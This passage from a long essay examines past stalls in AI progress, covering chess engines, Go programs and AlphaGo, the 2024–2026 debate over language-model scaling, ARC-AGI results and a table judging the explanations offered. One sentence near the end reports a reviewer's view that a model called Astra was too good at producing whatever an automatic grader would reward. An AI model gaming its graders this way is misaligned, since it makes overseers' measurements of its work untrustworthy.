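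Hippke's dates could be off by two years, and the experiment used a modern amount of memory, which few home computers had in 1994. The newer program's advantage also shrinks on very slow machines, because halving a program's search lowers its rating more when the search is already small. In similar tests of Houdini, another strong program, doubling the search from 8,000 to 16,000 positions per move added 237 points, but doubling it from two million to four million added only 79. Six halvings from about a million positions per move lowered its rating by 928 points. A 1-MIPS computer is about six halvings slower than the 486. If Stockfish lost as much as Houdini did, its rating on a PDP-10 of the 1970s would have been around 1,900, good enough to win most games at a chess club but far below Kasparov's level.

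### Old programs on new machines

The reverse experiment, running an old program on new hardware, is harder. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, offered a prize of $1,000 to $10,000 for it in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* Hippke tried it in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) with Rebel 6, a leading program of the 1990s, which lost all 1,000 games to Stockfish. The result shows that the newer program is much better, but not how much better, because a player who never scores has no measurable rating.

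Hippke then compared two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much computing power to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, home computer processors became about eight times faster. Running the older version eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on a public rating list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke credited hardware with 30 to 50 per cent of the progress and software with the rest.

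That calculation overstates hardware's share. The rating list and the team's tests both compare programs on equal machines, so the gaps of 379 and 631 points are due to software alone, and the 189 points from hardware must be added to them. Hardware then accounts for 23 to 33 per cent of the total gain. Counting in doublings of speed gives a similar answer, since the software was worth five doublings and the hardware supplied three. All these games were very fast, and the split could differ at tournament time controls.

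The split between software and hardware also depends on the standard a program has to reach. A later comparison used Fritz, which won the world computer chess championship in 1995. Twenty years of better software cut the computing power needed to win that event about fiftyfold, while twenty years of cheaper hardware cut the cost by much more than a thousandfold. But software mattered more for reaching the standard of 2015, because the old program gained little from extra speed at that level.

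Chess still mainly supports the compute explanation. Between 1957 and 1997 programmers kept the same basic method, ran it on ever faster machines, and got steadily better results. The experiments show that speed was enough, not that it was necessary. By 1994 a better program could have replaced a supercomputer, so the claim that existing machines were adequate and only the ideas were lacking would have been right about chess by then, though wrong in the 1970s. Some of the later software also depended on later hardware, because Stockfish's developers test each proposed change in thousands of games, which 1994 computers would have played far too slowly.

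### Why chess methods failed at Go

Go players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), published two months after Deep Blue's win, gives an average of about 200 possible moves per turn. Looking 14 moves ahead in chess, counting both sides, requires examining 50 or 60 billion positions after pruning. In Go it requires examining about ten thousand trillion, and a computer as fast as Deep Blue would have needed a year and a half for each move.

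Cutting the search from a year and a half to three minutes would take 18 doublings of speed. Computers were doubling in speed every 12 to 18 months, so this would have taken 18 to 27 years. The more serious problem was judging the positions at the end of the search. In chess, adding up the pieces gives a fair idea of who is winning. In Go all stones are alike, and territory that one side seems to own can change hands when the other side places a single stone. Experts sense whether a group of stones is "alive" (safe from capture) or "dead", but nobody could turn that judgement into a formula. A program that searched 14 moves ahead would still have had no reliable way to choose among the resulting positions.

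David Fotland, who wrote The Many Faces of Go, a leading program, told the newspaper that brute-force search was "completely and utterly worthless for Go". His program used about 1,100 patterns and 200 strategic ideas, such as attacking weak groups, to narrow 200 possible moves to five or ten. It was built much like an expert system and, like one, could not go far beyond what people had thought to write down.

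### A century or a decade

Piet Hut, an astrophysicist at Princeton's Institute for Advanced Study, said in the same article that "it may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", or even longer. He added that a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat every existing program within a few months. The article presented Go as a test of AI in general, and said that a computer defeating a human champion would be a sign that artificial intelligence was becoming "as good as the real thing". In 2002, The New York Times' *In an Ancient Game, Computing's Future* reported that Fotland still thought a strong Go program would teach people more about making computers think like people than a strong chess program would.

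Hsu disagreed about brute force. In 2007 he complained that the best Go programs "still can’t beat good human players" (quoted in Atlas Obscura's *Finally, A Computer Beat a Human Champion in the Game of Go*), but he expected that Deep Blue's kind of search would produce a champion Go program within about ten years.

In May 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone, also guessed "maybe ten years", though he said he did not like making predictions. A program beat a professional seventeen months later. Levinovitz (2014) reported Coulom's guess in *Wired*, in *The Mystery of Go, the Ancient Game That Computers Still Can't Win*. He rejected the idea of Go as humanity's last stand, but thought the matches helped show "just how far machines have to go" before they had anything like human intelligence.

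### Monte Carlo tree search

By 2014 programs no longer needed a formula for scoring unfinished positions. A finished game of Go is easy to score, so a program can judge a position by playing many quick, nearly random games from it to the end and counting the wins. If Black wins 60 per cent of the games from one position and 40 per cent from another, the first is probably better for Black. This is a Monte Carlo method, meaning one that estimates something by random sampling. The physicist Bernd Brügmann had tried it in Go in 1993, with weak results.

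In 2006 Coulom and others combined the random games with a search tree, so that the program spends most of its games on the moves that have done best so far. It must also keep testing the others, because a good move may have had bad luck. One common rule gives each move the score

*w*/*n* + √(ln *N* / *n*),

where *n* is the number of games that began with the move, *w* is how many of them it won, and *N* is the number of games so far for all moves together. The program tries the move with the highest score next. Suppose move A has won 60 games out of 100 and move B has won 4 out of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.22 = 0.82, and B scores 0.40 + 0.69 = 1.09. The program tries B, although B has the worse record, because ten games are not much evidence. If B has won 20 games out of 50 by the time it has had a longer trial, its score drops to about 0.72 and the program returns to A. It applies the same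 rule to the replies, the replies to the replies, and so on, so the tree grows deepest along the most promising lines.

Monte Carlo tree search quickly brought programs to advanced amateur level on a small nine-by-nine board, and later to strong amateur level on the full board. Progress against professionals then seems to have slowed. In Go, the weaker player can be given free moves at the start, called handicap stones. With four handicap stones, Zen beat the professional Masaki Takemiya in 2012 and Crazy Stone beat Yoshio Ishida in 2013. In August 2016, according to the list of matches at computer-go.info, Zen lost to a professional despite having two stones, though it ran without a neural network like the one AlphaGo used to score positions. These are only a few games against different people, so they are weak evidence of a plateau. But Google's January 2016 announcement, *AlphaGo*, still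 described existing programs as playing at amateur level.

Specialists expected to get further with the same approach. Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto (2014), who had all worked on game-playing programs, suggested in *IEEE Spectrum* that randomness might finally let AI master Go.

### AlphaGo's networks

DeepMind, a London company that Google owns, kept the tree search and added two convolutional networks of the same general type as AlexNet. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how they work. The policy network assigns a probability to each move in a position, so the search can ignore most moves. The value network estimates who will win, so the search doesn't have to continue to the end of the game.

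The policy network first learned to predict human moves from about 30 million positions in games between strong amateurs on an internet server. It predicted 57 per cent of moves correctly in games it had not seen, compared with 44.4 per cent for the best earlier program. A second version improved by playing against older versions of itself. Without any search, it won 85 per cent of its games against Pachi, a program that ran 100,000 random games for every move.

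The value network was harder to train. Successive positions in a game differ by only one stone but share the same result, so the network memorised results instead of learning to evaluate positions. Its error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team made up for the shortage of data with computing power, by having the policy network play 30 million games against itself and using only one position from each. The errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

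During a game, AlphaGo chooses which moves to explore by adding a bonus to each move's average result. The bonus is proportional to the probability the policy network gives the move, divided by one plus the number of times the search has already tried it. An untried move given 40 per cent gets forty times the bonus of an untried move given 1 per cent. When the search reaches a new position, AlphaGo averages the value network's estimate with the result of one quick game.

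In October 2015 AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, the European champion, by five games to none. Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought such a win was "at least a decade away". In March 2016 a stronger version beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in history, by four games to one. The team had also measured what each part of the program contributed by rating versions with parts removed, all run on the same machine with 48 processors and eight graphics cards. Fan Hui's rating was 2,908 on the team's own scale.

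| Policy network | Value network | Quick games | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 2,890 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 2,416 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 2,177 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 2,077 |
| No | Yes | No | 1,655 |
| Yes, without search | No | No | 1,517 |
| No | No | Yes | 1,457 |

The last row is an ordinary Monte Carlo program. Adding the value network raised its rating by 620 points, adding the policy network by 959, and adding both by 1,433. Crazy Stone was rated 1,929 on a smaller machine with 32 processors, so AlphaGo's hardware alone did not make a strong program. AlphaGo gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and still won 77 per cent of their games.

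### What Go needed besides speed

The same tournament included GnuGo, which used the best search methods from before 2006. On a 2015 computer it had a rating of 431, about 1,500 points below Crazy Stone. Faster machines since 1997 had not made up for the lack of Monte Carlo tree search. That makes a good case for the missing-principle explanation, although GnuGo ran on only one processor. Thompson and colleagues' figures also support that explanation. They found that computing power accounted for 49 per cent of the variation among Go programs, compared with 88 per cent in chess.

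The networks were a less novel idea, since LeCun had used convolutional networks to recognize digits in 1989, but they also needed modern hardware. Training took 50 graphics cards a little over four weeks, or about four years of work for a single card. Even if those cards were no faster than AlexNet's, a 500-MIPS home computer of 1998 would have needed more than 10,000 years. The largest supercomputers of that year could have done it in about two years, but only if somebody had known exactly what to train. During play, AlphaGo examined about 60,000 positions a second, far fewer than Deep Blue, but each one took much more calculation. Thompson and colleagues estimate very roughly that the version that beat Lee Sedol used 7,500 times as much computing power as Deep Blue. Hsu's ten-year forecast was therefore close on the date, though only half right about the reason.

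In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from random play, learned only from games against itself, and became stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, which showed that a shortage of human games had not been what held Go programs back. Extra speed also remained valuable once programs used neural networks. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), a public reconstruction of DeepMind's later method, found that doubling the amount of search still added about 200 Elo points to the fully trained program's rating.

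Neural networks then improved chess programs, which had already reached Kasparov's level without them. DeepMind's AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, and Stockfish's developers later added a small neural network to score positions but kept their alpha-beta search. *PAWN* (2026) rates Stockfish's first version at 2,747 and the current one at 3,692. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), another DeepMind network reached grandmaster level in fast online games without search.

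The people who doubted Go programs in 1997 correctly identified pattern recognition as the missing ability, but they wrongly assumed that a machine could have it only as part of something close to human intelligence. AlphaGo, which could do nothing but play Go, recognised patterns on the board better than any person.

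## Language models, 2024 to 2026: the claim that scaling had stopped working

A language model such as OpenAI's GPT-4 first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text that people have written, much as AlphaGo's policy network first learned to predict the next move in games between people. Developers call this stage pretraining. From 2019 to 2023 they got most of their improvements by scaling, which means pretraining larger networks on more text with more computing power. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-3 (2020) at about 3 × 10^23 operations and that of GPT-4 (2023) at roughly seventy times as many. In 2024 and 2025 several prominent researchers and much of the press concluded that scaling had stopped working.

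### A prize for new ideas

In June 2024 François Chollet, an AI researcher at Google, and Mike Knoop, a software entrepreneur, offered more than a million dollars for beating a test that Chollet had devised in 2019. Each puzzle in the test, now called ARC-AGI-1, shows patterns of coloured squares before and after some change. In an easy one, the change might be to colour the inside of every closed outline yellow. After a few examples, the solver must make the same change to a new pattern. Every puzzle has its own rule, so practice on other puzzles helps only a little. People find most of the puzzles easy, but GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model that summer, solved about 5 per cent.

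ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, later wrote that progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) "had stalled" when the contest began, because every notable system was a language model built the same way. AGI usually means a machine that can match people at every kind of mental work. The introduction to Sequoia Capital's interview with Knoop, *Zapier's Mike Knoop launches ARC Prize to Jumpstart New Ideas for AGI*, mentions a "growing consensus" that language, scale and computing power would not be enough.

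Chollet thought a principle was missing, because language models mostly reapplied memorised solutions and could not work out a new one on the spot. He also blamed OpenAI for setting the field back five to ten years by drawing nearly everyone into language models and ending the habit of publishing openly.

Six days after the launch, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, reported a score of 50 per cent on the public puzzles with GPT-4o. He had the model write about 8,000 short programs for each puzzle and kept the ones that reproduced the examples. GPT-4o solved only about 5 per cent when it answered directly, so much of its failure came from how people were using it. But Greenblatt had supplied the search and the check himself, and Chollet had long argued that a language model needed additions like these.

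No entrant in the 2024 ARC Prize contest reached the 85 per cent on hidden puzzles needed to win the main prize. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) reported in *ARC Prize 2024* that the best score had risen from 33 to 55.5 per cent during the year, and still called the benchmark the most important unsolved one in AI.

### The reports of November 2024

On 9 November 2024 The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Some OpenAI staff thought Orion was no more reliable than older models at certain tasks, such as coding. Bloomberg then published similar reports of disappointing models at Google and Anthropic.

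Ilya Sutskever, who had helped build AlexNet and later co-founded OpenAI, told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued. He said the 2010s had been "the age of scaling" and researchers were now back in an age of discovery. At a conference in December, he blamed the plateau on a shortage of data. Computers keep getting faster, he said, but "we have but one internet", and he compared its text to a fossil fuel that developers were using up. He did not think AI had reached its limit, and he named several possible next steps, including programs that use more computing power on each answer.

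Gary Marcus, Lenat's co-author, took the same news as confirmation that language models had reached "a point of diminishing returns". He had written in 2022, a year before GPT-4 appeared, that deep learning was "hitting a wall". He thought the approach lacked explicit symbols and models of the world, and that training on more text would not supply them.

Others denied that anything had stalled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, posted "there is no wall" within a week of the first report. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but he also had access to unpublished results, some of which OpenAI announced five weeks later.

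### What the scaling law had predicted

Smaller gains from larger models should not have surprised anyone who knew the published formulas. Researchers measure pretraining by its loss. For each token, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 and a probability of one quarter gives 1.39, so lower is better. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this formula to several hundred models:

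L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here *L* is the average loss, *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of training tokens. The constant *E* is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and infinite text, because people's next words are never fully predictable. The table uses the constants that Hoffmann and colleagues found (E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34, β = 0.28). It starts from a model with 70 billion weights and shows how each tenfold increase in computing power, split evenly between weights and text, changes the loss.

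| Computing power | Weights | Training tokens | Loss | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.937 | |
| 10 times | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.865 | 0.072 |
| 100 times | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.814 | 0.051 |
| 1,000 times | 2.2 trillion | 44 trillion | 1.778 | 0.036 |

Each tenfold increase in computation brings about 70 per cent of the improvement that the previous one did, so the formula itself predicts that gains will shrink. To show that scaling had failed, the reports would have needed to give a loss clearly above the predicted one, and they gave no losses. The formula also does not specify how much a given fall in loss improves a model's ability to do mathematics or write programs.

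In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated that there were about 300 trillion tokens of public human text and expected developers to use them up between 2026 and 2032. Good text was getting scarce when Sutskever spoke, but it had not run out.

### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It cost thirty times as much as GPT-4o per input token, and OpenAI withdrew it from its API within five months. Many people took this as the failure the press had predicted, but OpenAI's own comparison at launch supports a different reading. The last column shows o3-mini, a small model that had gone through a second stage of training.

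| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| Repairing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
| Freelance programming jobs (SWE-Lancer) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on all four tests and solved four times as many mathematics problems. Scaling was still producing better models, but OpenAI had found a much cheaper way to produce models that did even better on three of the tests.

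OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. For two years, people had expected it to improve on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Marcus called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming", and Cal Newport asked in *The New Yorker* whether AI might not get much better than this. Most users were comparing GPT-5 with o3, which was four months old, rather than with GPT-4. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI had used less computing power to train GPT-5 than to train GPT-4.5, because the same computing power brought larger gains in the second stage of training, after pretraining. If that is right, GPT-5 did not test whether larger pretraining runs still worked.

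Between these two releases, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the society that had held the "AI winter" panel in 1984, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academic researchers. About 76 per cent thought that scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. People often cited this as evidence of a stall, but the question was about reaching AGI, so someone could expect ten more years of rapid progress and still answer "unlikely". "Current approaches" is also vague, because the approach was already changing by then.

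### Training on problems with checkable answers

A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token it produces, however hard the question is. It can do more calculation only by writing more tokens, which it can then read back. For example, it is hard for a model to multiply 47 by 36 at once, but easy for it to write that 47 × 30 is 1,410, that 47 × 6 is 282, and that the two add up to 1,692.

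In September 2024, two months before the reports that scaling had stopped working, OpenAI released o1, which had learned to write long chains of reasoning steps before answering. Developers call a model of this kind a reasoning model. OpenAI had trained o1 on problems whose answers a program could check, using reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that AlphaGo used when it played against itself. o1 solved 74 per cent of a set of competition problems, while GPT-4o solved about 10 per cent.

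The Chinese company DeepSeek published a method of this kind in January 2025. The model tries each problem several times. If two of eight attempts reach the right answer, the average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above the average and each failure is 0.25 below it. Training then makes every token in the successful attempts more probable and every token in the failures less probable, roughly in proportion to those differences. Nobody grades the individual steps. Habits such as checking a result or giving up on a dead end become more common because they appear more often in successful attempts.

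If all eight attempts at a problem fail, no attempt is better than the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds on one attempt in a thousand has less than a 1 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in eight, while one that succeeds on one in ten has a 57 per cent chance. Reinforcement learning therefore needs a model that is already fairly good. The models of 2019 would have succeeded too rarely to learn much this way, but by 2024 scaled-up pretraining had produced models that were good enough.

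DeepSeek's results show how much the second stage could add. DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a finished base model using reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of human reasoning. The model's score on the same mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71.0 per cent. By DeepSeek's figures, this training took about 101,000 hours of graphics processor time, less than 4 per cent of the 2.8 million hours used for the base model.

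More computation at the time of use also helps. Noam Brown of OpenAI, who had earlier built poker programs, said in 2024 that letting one of them compute for 20 seconds per hand had helped as much as making it 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer. Reuters printed this in the same story as Sutskever's remark about the plateau, and described o1 as a way around the problem. People announced the supposed stall when the method that ended it was already in use, as had happened in speech recognition in 2010.

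### The ARC tests fall

In December 2024 OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, scored 87.5 per cent on the first ARC test, using what Maginative's *The ARC Prize will Become a Nonprofit that Benchmarks AGI* calls "extensive computing power". It scored 75.7 per cent with about 1/172 of that computing power. OpenAI had included the public practice puzzles in o3's training. Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough, said that no amount of extra computing power would have got GPT-4 to the same score, and then made the test harder twice.

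ARC-AGI-2 has the same kind of puzzle, but with several rules acting at once. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small video games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the aim. The score depends on how many actions a program needs compared with people new to the game.

| Date | Test | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | o3 | 3% |
| December 2025 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 54.2% |
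| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-2 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| March 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | Best model at launch | 0.51% |
| July 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% |
| September 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| November 2026 | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

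The o3 score comes from Chollet and colleagues' 2025 paper *ARC-AGI-2*. Mowshowitz (2026) relays ARC Prize's figures for GPT-6.2 Astra in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The two setups differ in their harness, the software that passes the game to the model and returns the model's moves. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from move to move and condenses the record when it gets too long.

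Scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend heavily on how a model is run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness. With the two settings enabled, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had existing models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. Without any change to the models' weights, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95 per cent on the public games, up from 13 per cent, and two Claude models together scored 99 per cent. The team reran low-scoring games on a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Even so, the official scores of July 2026 greatly understated what the models could do, and are a good example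 of a measure that hid progress.

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, drew the opposite lesson from GPT-6 Astra's September results, which were 62.7 per cent on the standard harness and 99.9 per cent on the adapted one. The harness explains the gap between those two scores, but not the rise from 7.78 to 62.7 per cent in about two months, because both the earlier and later scores used the standard harness. The adapted harness was also not enough by itself, since tripling either of Sol's scores gives at most 40 per cent. Thinking longer raised GPT-6 Astra's score on the standard harness from 38.6 per cent at medium effort to 62.7 per cent at maximum effort. It also lowered the cost from $48,090 to $26,098, because the model finished the games in fewer moves.

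The contest for ARC-AGI-2 controlled the conditions more tightly. In both 2025 and 2026, entries had to run without internet access for at most twelve hours on four modest graphics cards. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winning score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent between the two contests. Computing power at the time of use stayed the same, so it can't explain the rise. The entrants started from better free models, which other companies had trained with unknown amounts of computing power. But one entry, a network with only 76 million weights trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

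Another top entry, described in Frieder (2026), *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, shows what the improvement consisted of. It scored 87.22 per cent with a free Chinese model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The model's 176 billion weights would take up about 350 gigabytes in the usual format, and the four cards have only 96. To make it fit, Frieder removed parts of the network and stored most of the rest in three bits per weight instead of sixteen. Several copies of the model then wrote and tested programs for each puzzle, and another copy reviewed their answers. Chollet and Knoop had launched the contest to find a new idea, but this entry reached the target by combining many small ideas. Frieder concluded that no single component was responsible for the result.

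### A new principle, or compute spent differently

Pretraining loss does not register what a model learns in the second stage, so comparing it with an index of general ability separates the two. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published such a comparison. Jared Kaplan is Anthropic's chief science officer and did some of the first work on scaling laws. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a summary in Japanese, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

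| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the best pretraining of the four and gained ten points over GPT-4o from it. The first reasoning model gained 15.5 points with no improvement in pretraining, and the second gained 22 with hardly any. Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly equal losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

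So the new stage of training contributed more to progress than scaling did in those years. It is harder to call it a missing principle of the kind Chollet had in mind, because reinforcement learning is decades old, AlphaGo had already depended on it, and researchers had known since 2022 that language models do better when they write out their steps. By Brooks's test, it was an idea people already had but could not yet use. But it was not simply more computing power either, as DeepSeek's 4 per cent shows. Chollet was right that pretraining larger models would not be the quickest way forward, but he overestimated how far from language models researchers would have to look for a quicker one.

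Reinforcement learning initially added little to the computing power used in training, but developers scaled it up once it worked. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, the company indicated that it had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

Researchers have also tried to estimate how much better methods contribute over longer periods. They usually measure how much less computing power a new method needs to reach a given level of ability, a definition that Epoch AI's *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* explains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Anson Ho and colleagues (2025), estimated that the computing power needed falls about sixfold a year. Few models of different ages have been tested on the same benchmarks, so Ho and colleagues used models tested on more than one to link the benchmarks and place every model on a single scale.

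Kaplan wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report in Chinese, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said at about the same time that the company had trained most of the models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, which is less than five times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Improvement of sixfold a year for three years gives a factor of 216. On a logarithmic scale, better methods would then account for more than three quarters of the progress from GPT-4 to those models, and larger training runs for the rest. This calculation is rough because it compares two companies and assumes that the sixfold rate held throughout.

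Kaplan nevertheless called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This fits what he wrote about algorithms, because developers need compute to test which methods work. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used most of its research compute in 2024 for experiments rather than for the final training of the models it released. Developers can therefore make training runs smaller and still use a very large amount of compute, as in the development of Stockfish.

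The split between methods and computing power may not be well defined. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, by Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025), started from an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they tested individual techniques on small models, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Most of the remainder came from changes whose benefit depends on scale, above all the move to the transformer from the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* reports their finding that the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM with 10^15 operations, 28 times with 10^17, and, by extrapolation, 91 times at the scale its inventors used when they introduced it. Without the growth in computing power, the transformer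 would have improved efficiency much less, and a researcher with small machines might have passed it over.

Two critiques suggest that ideas contributed more than Gundlach and colleagues found in their tests on small models, though neither gives a total. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* lists techniques in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues did not test, such as dividing a network into 256 "experts" and using only eight of them for each token. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that engineers work hard to keep ever larger groups of processors busy. If they succeed, the statistics show only an increase in computing power and omit the ideas that made it possible.

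Pretraining did not end either. In November 2025 Oriol Vinyals of Google DeepMind credited part of the large improvement in Gemini 3 to it and saw "no walls in sight". A year later OpenAI published the pretraining losses of 13 models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. Even before the acceleration, the loss fell by 0.028 in the nine months between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, so the acceleration may partly reflect a greater emphasis on code in training. It is still hard to reconcile with the view that pretraining had run out of data in 2024. Sutskever had said only that pretraining "as we know it" would end, and developers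 may have changed their methods enough to make that true.

### What the critics got right

Marcus claimed vindication in September 2026, on different grounds. ARC Prize had observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand to track the pieces. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Marcus called this "*extraordinarily* vindicating" after nearly a decade of arguing for symbolic models of the world. The claim has some merit, since the best results on these tests do come from models that write down explicit rules or programs and check them. But the models learned to do this through neural network training, and Marcus had expected such networks to need symbolic machinery from outside. The harness that Zeng and colleagues built is closer to what he had recommended.

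Case and Danger, in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, solved 13.33 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles with a purely symbolic program, which had no neural network and used 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, the program scored 31.53 per cent on the contest's leaderboard. The network alone scored 24 per cent, and the language models of 2026 scored far higher than the combination.

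Marcus also asked how robust GPT-6.2 Astra's models of the world were, and expected it to do best where a program can check the answer. That expectation follows from the training method. In *OpenAI’s amazing — but vastly oversold — new model Astra*, he accused people who drew sweeping conclusions from Astra's successes of the fallacy of composition, assuming that what holds for a part holds for the whole. Mowshowitz, who follows new models closely and expects AI to become very powerful, found that Astra could solve extremely hard problems but often misjudged what its user wanted, which a program cannot easily check. He also thought it too good at producing whatever an automatic grader would reward.

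Results vary by field even where programs can check the answers. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* ranked GPT-6 Astra first in general ability, and the model led on tests of mathematics but not of software engineering.

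## Which explanations proved right

The seven cases contain ten stalls because neural networks and speech recognition each stalled twice, and chess and Go programs, which share a case, had different problems. Each verdict in the table applies to the specific thing that people at the time said was missing, such as a theory of language. A general claim that some idea was missing could hardly be proved wrong, since every success includes something new.

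"Supported" means that supplying the ingredient ended the stall when supplying other things had not. "Partly supported" means that ending the stall also required something else, or that people correctly identified the problem but proposed the wrong solution. "Refuted" means that the stall ended without the ingredient, or continued after people supplied it.

| Goal | Dates | What ended the stall | Explanations offered, with verdicts |
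|---|---|---|---|
| Machine translation | 1966–1990 | IBM's statistical method, with faster computers and millions of paired sentences | Theory of language: refuted. Compute: partly supported. Text to learn from: partly supported. Impossible goal: refuted |
| General problem solving | 1960s–about 2020 | Large language models | Way to represent knowledge: partly supported. Compute: partly supported. More facts: partly supported. Impossible for digital computers: refuted |
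| Neural networks with hidden layers | Mid-1960s–1986 | Backpropagation | Way to train hidden layers: supported. Sterile approach: refuted |
| Neural networks for ordinary photographs | Mid-1990s–2012 | AlexNet, with ImageNet and graphics processors | Data: partly supported. Compute: partly supported. Better settings: partly supported. Mathematical theory: refuted |
| Broad ability from expert systems | Late 1980s onward | Nothing, though language models reached much of the goal another way | Principle of self-organisation: partly supported. Common sense: partly supported. Faster inference machines: refuted. Impossible goal: refuted |
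| Dictation | 1969–1997 | Statistical models, then cheaper computing | A native speaker's intelligence: refuted. Compute: partly supported |
| Transcribing conversation | About 2004–2011 | Deep networks on graphics processors | Understanding of meaning: refuted. Better method: partly supported. Too little funding and testing: undecided |
| Chess | 1968–1997 | Faster machines running the same basic search | Compute: supported. Human-like strategy: refuted |
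| Go | 1990s–2015 | Monte Carlo tree search, then neural networks | Pattern recognition: partly supported. Compute: partly supported. General intelligence: refuted |
| Language models | 2024 | Training on problems with checkable answers | Idea from outside language models: partly supported. Text running out: undecided. Scaling cannot reach AGI: undecided |

### The contested verdicts

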